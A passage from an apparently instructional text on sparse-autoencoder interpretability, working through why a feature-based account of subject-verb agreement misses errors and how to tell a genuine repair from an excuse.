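Errors in early layers started larger, and later layers amplified them. In GPT-2 small, the choice of layer mattered much less. The test itself may have caused some of the damage, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 strongest features on each token, whatever rule the SAE had used in training.

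A certificate is also a weak test. The layer 30 SAE passes easily, yet its reconstruction changed the model's most likely token about a third of the time. An account built on that SAE could leave out whatever determines the token in those cases. The certificate describes whole reconstructions averaged over many texts, so it can't show whether the reconstruction error cancelled one feature's effect on one input.

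To test whether the reconstruction error e caused a failed prediction, researchers can delete e from the activation and measure the output again. To first order, e contributes e · ∇F, where F is the lead of "is" over "are". The model makes another mistake that the account missed on "The crew near the old houses". The account predicts a lead of 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, but the measured lead is −0.7. Deleting e raises the lead to 0.5, so e was contributing −1.2.

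The researchers do this for the 18 missed errors that silence didn't explain. The model then chooses the right verb in 12 of them, while deleting random vectors of the same length corrects none. In these 12, the features' behaviour matched the account, but something the dictionary doesn't represent outweighed them.

### Another dictionary would have given another account

A larger dictionary may have a feature for something that a smaller one leaves in the error. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compares SAEs of different sizes by moving features between them. If adding a feature from a larger SAE improves a smaller one's reconstruction, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. The reconstruction gets worse when the smaller SAE already represented the same thing.

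The study used eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of these was active on "make sure". On text where it was active, reconstruction error was higher by 0.589 for the smaller SAE but by only 0.293 for the larger one.

Larger dictionaries also merge concepts. A small one might represent "blue" and "square" separately, while a large one has a single feature for "blue square", which lowers the sparsity penalty. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features, and it split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These splits explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. Still, a language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of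 the time.

The amount of training data matters too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma-2-2B SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and by decoder directions both paired it with the same feature in a 500-million-token SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

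| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK SAE | Shared features, ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction at 25 to 50 million tokens was already close to its level at 500 million, so good reconstruction doesn't mean that another run would find the same features. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. Completely independent runs might share even fewer features. Earlier work that they cite found substantially different features when only the random starting weights changed, although the features that varied between runs carried little predictive information.

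Two dictionaries can yield different accounts of the same model. This doesn't matter if the accounts predict the same outputs. If they disagree on some inputs, running the model on those inputs will show which is wrong. Researchers should decide beforehand how to build the second account.

The agreement researchers rebuild their account from an SAE with 65,536 features. One feature that the original dictionary lacked is active on collective nouns such as "crew" and "staff", which British writers often treat as plural. Most of the reconstruction error in the 12 fragments lies along this feature's direction.

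### Another part of the model compensates or takes over

Compensation mainly affects predictions about interventions. Suppose ablating feature 118 in "The key to the old cabinets" lowers the lead of "is" by 1, when the account predicted 3. The researchers repeat the ablation while holding the later components at their original values. If the lead now falls by 3, those components had been making up the difference:

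total change = direct change + change through later components

−1 = −3 + 2

If it still falls by only 1, the account has overstated the feature's effect.

The evidence for this fault is less direct than for the others. The three Qwen features that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed are a possible case, since the placeholder codes appeared only when all three were off. An ablation can also be made at too late a layer. Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention had copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, and changing the original word had little effect. A researcher who ablated the feature there might wrongly conclude that the model never used it.

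A second mechanism may determine the answer on unaltered inputs. To test for one, researchers can patch in all the named features from an input whose correct answer is the other one. If the output doesn't change to that answer, something outside the account is determining it. Six of the 38 missed errors are still unexplained. In these, the four features have their usual activations, and neither deleting the reconstruction error nor changing the dictionary helps. Patching all four features changes the verb in most fragments but not in these six. This suggests another mechanism but doesn't identify it, and six cases are too few to show what they have in common.

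### Repairs and excuses

Researchers can use each diagnosis to repair the account by changing what it predicts on inputs nobody has run, and those new predictions can also fail. If they drop the failures from the count but leave the predictions as they were, they are only excusing the failures.

| Missed errors | Excuse | Repair | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, with feature 118 silent | "The account never applied to these fragments." | Narrow the label to singular subjects that don't end in s. | The model will write "are" after "The canvas near the old churches" but "is" after "The painting near the old churches". |
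| 12, with the effect in the reconstruction error | "The SAE was inaccurate here." | Add the feature for collective nouns, which pushes towards "are". | New collective nouns will cause errors, and ablating the added feature will prevent them. |
| 6, unexplained | "Another mechanism must have taken over." | None yet. | None, so these still count as failures. |

The first excuse could become a legitimate restriction if the researchers predicted only where a feature for the subject's number is active, and checked this before looking at the output. They would then have to report the lower coverage, since the relevant feature was inactive on at least 49 of the 400 fragments.

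Narrowing a label can also be a way to excuse a failed prediction. Correcting "n't" to "can't" is useful because the new label predicts that the feature will be inactive on contractions nobody has tried. A label that only lists the words that have activated the feature so far would fit every past result but predict nothing about new words.

On the old fragments, the repaired account catches 42 + 20 + 12 = 74 of the 80 errors. If the two new rules add nine false alarms to the original 28, balanced accuracy rises from 71.9 to (92.5 + 88.4)/2 = 90.5 percent. But the researchers wrote both rules after reading these fragments, so they need to register the repaired account again and test it on fresh ones. Half of the fresh fragments should have new subjects that end in s or are collective nouns, and half should have matched subjects with neither feature. If the model makes as many errors on the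 matched half as on the other half, the repairs were wrong.
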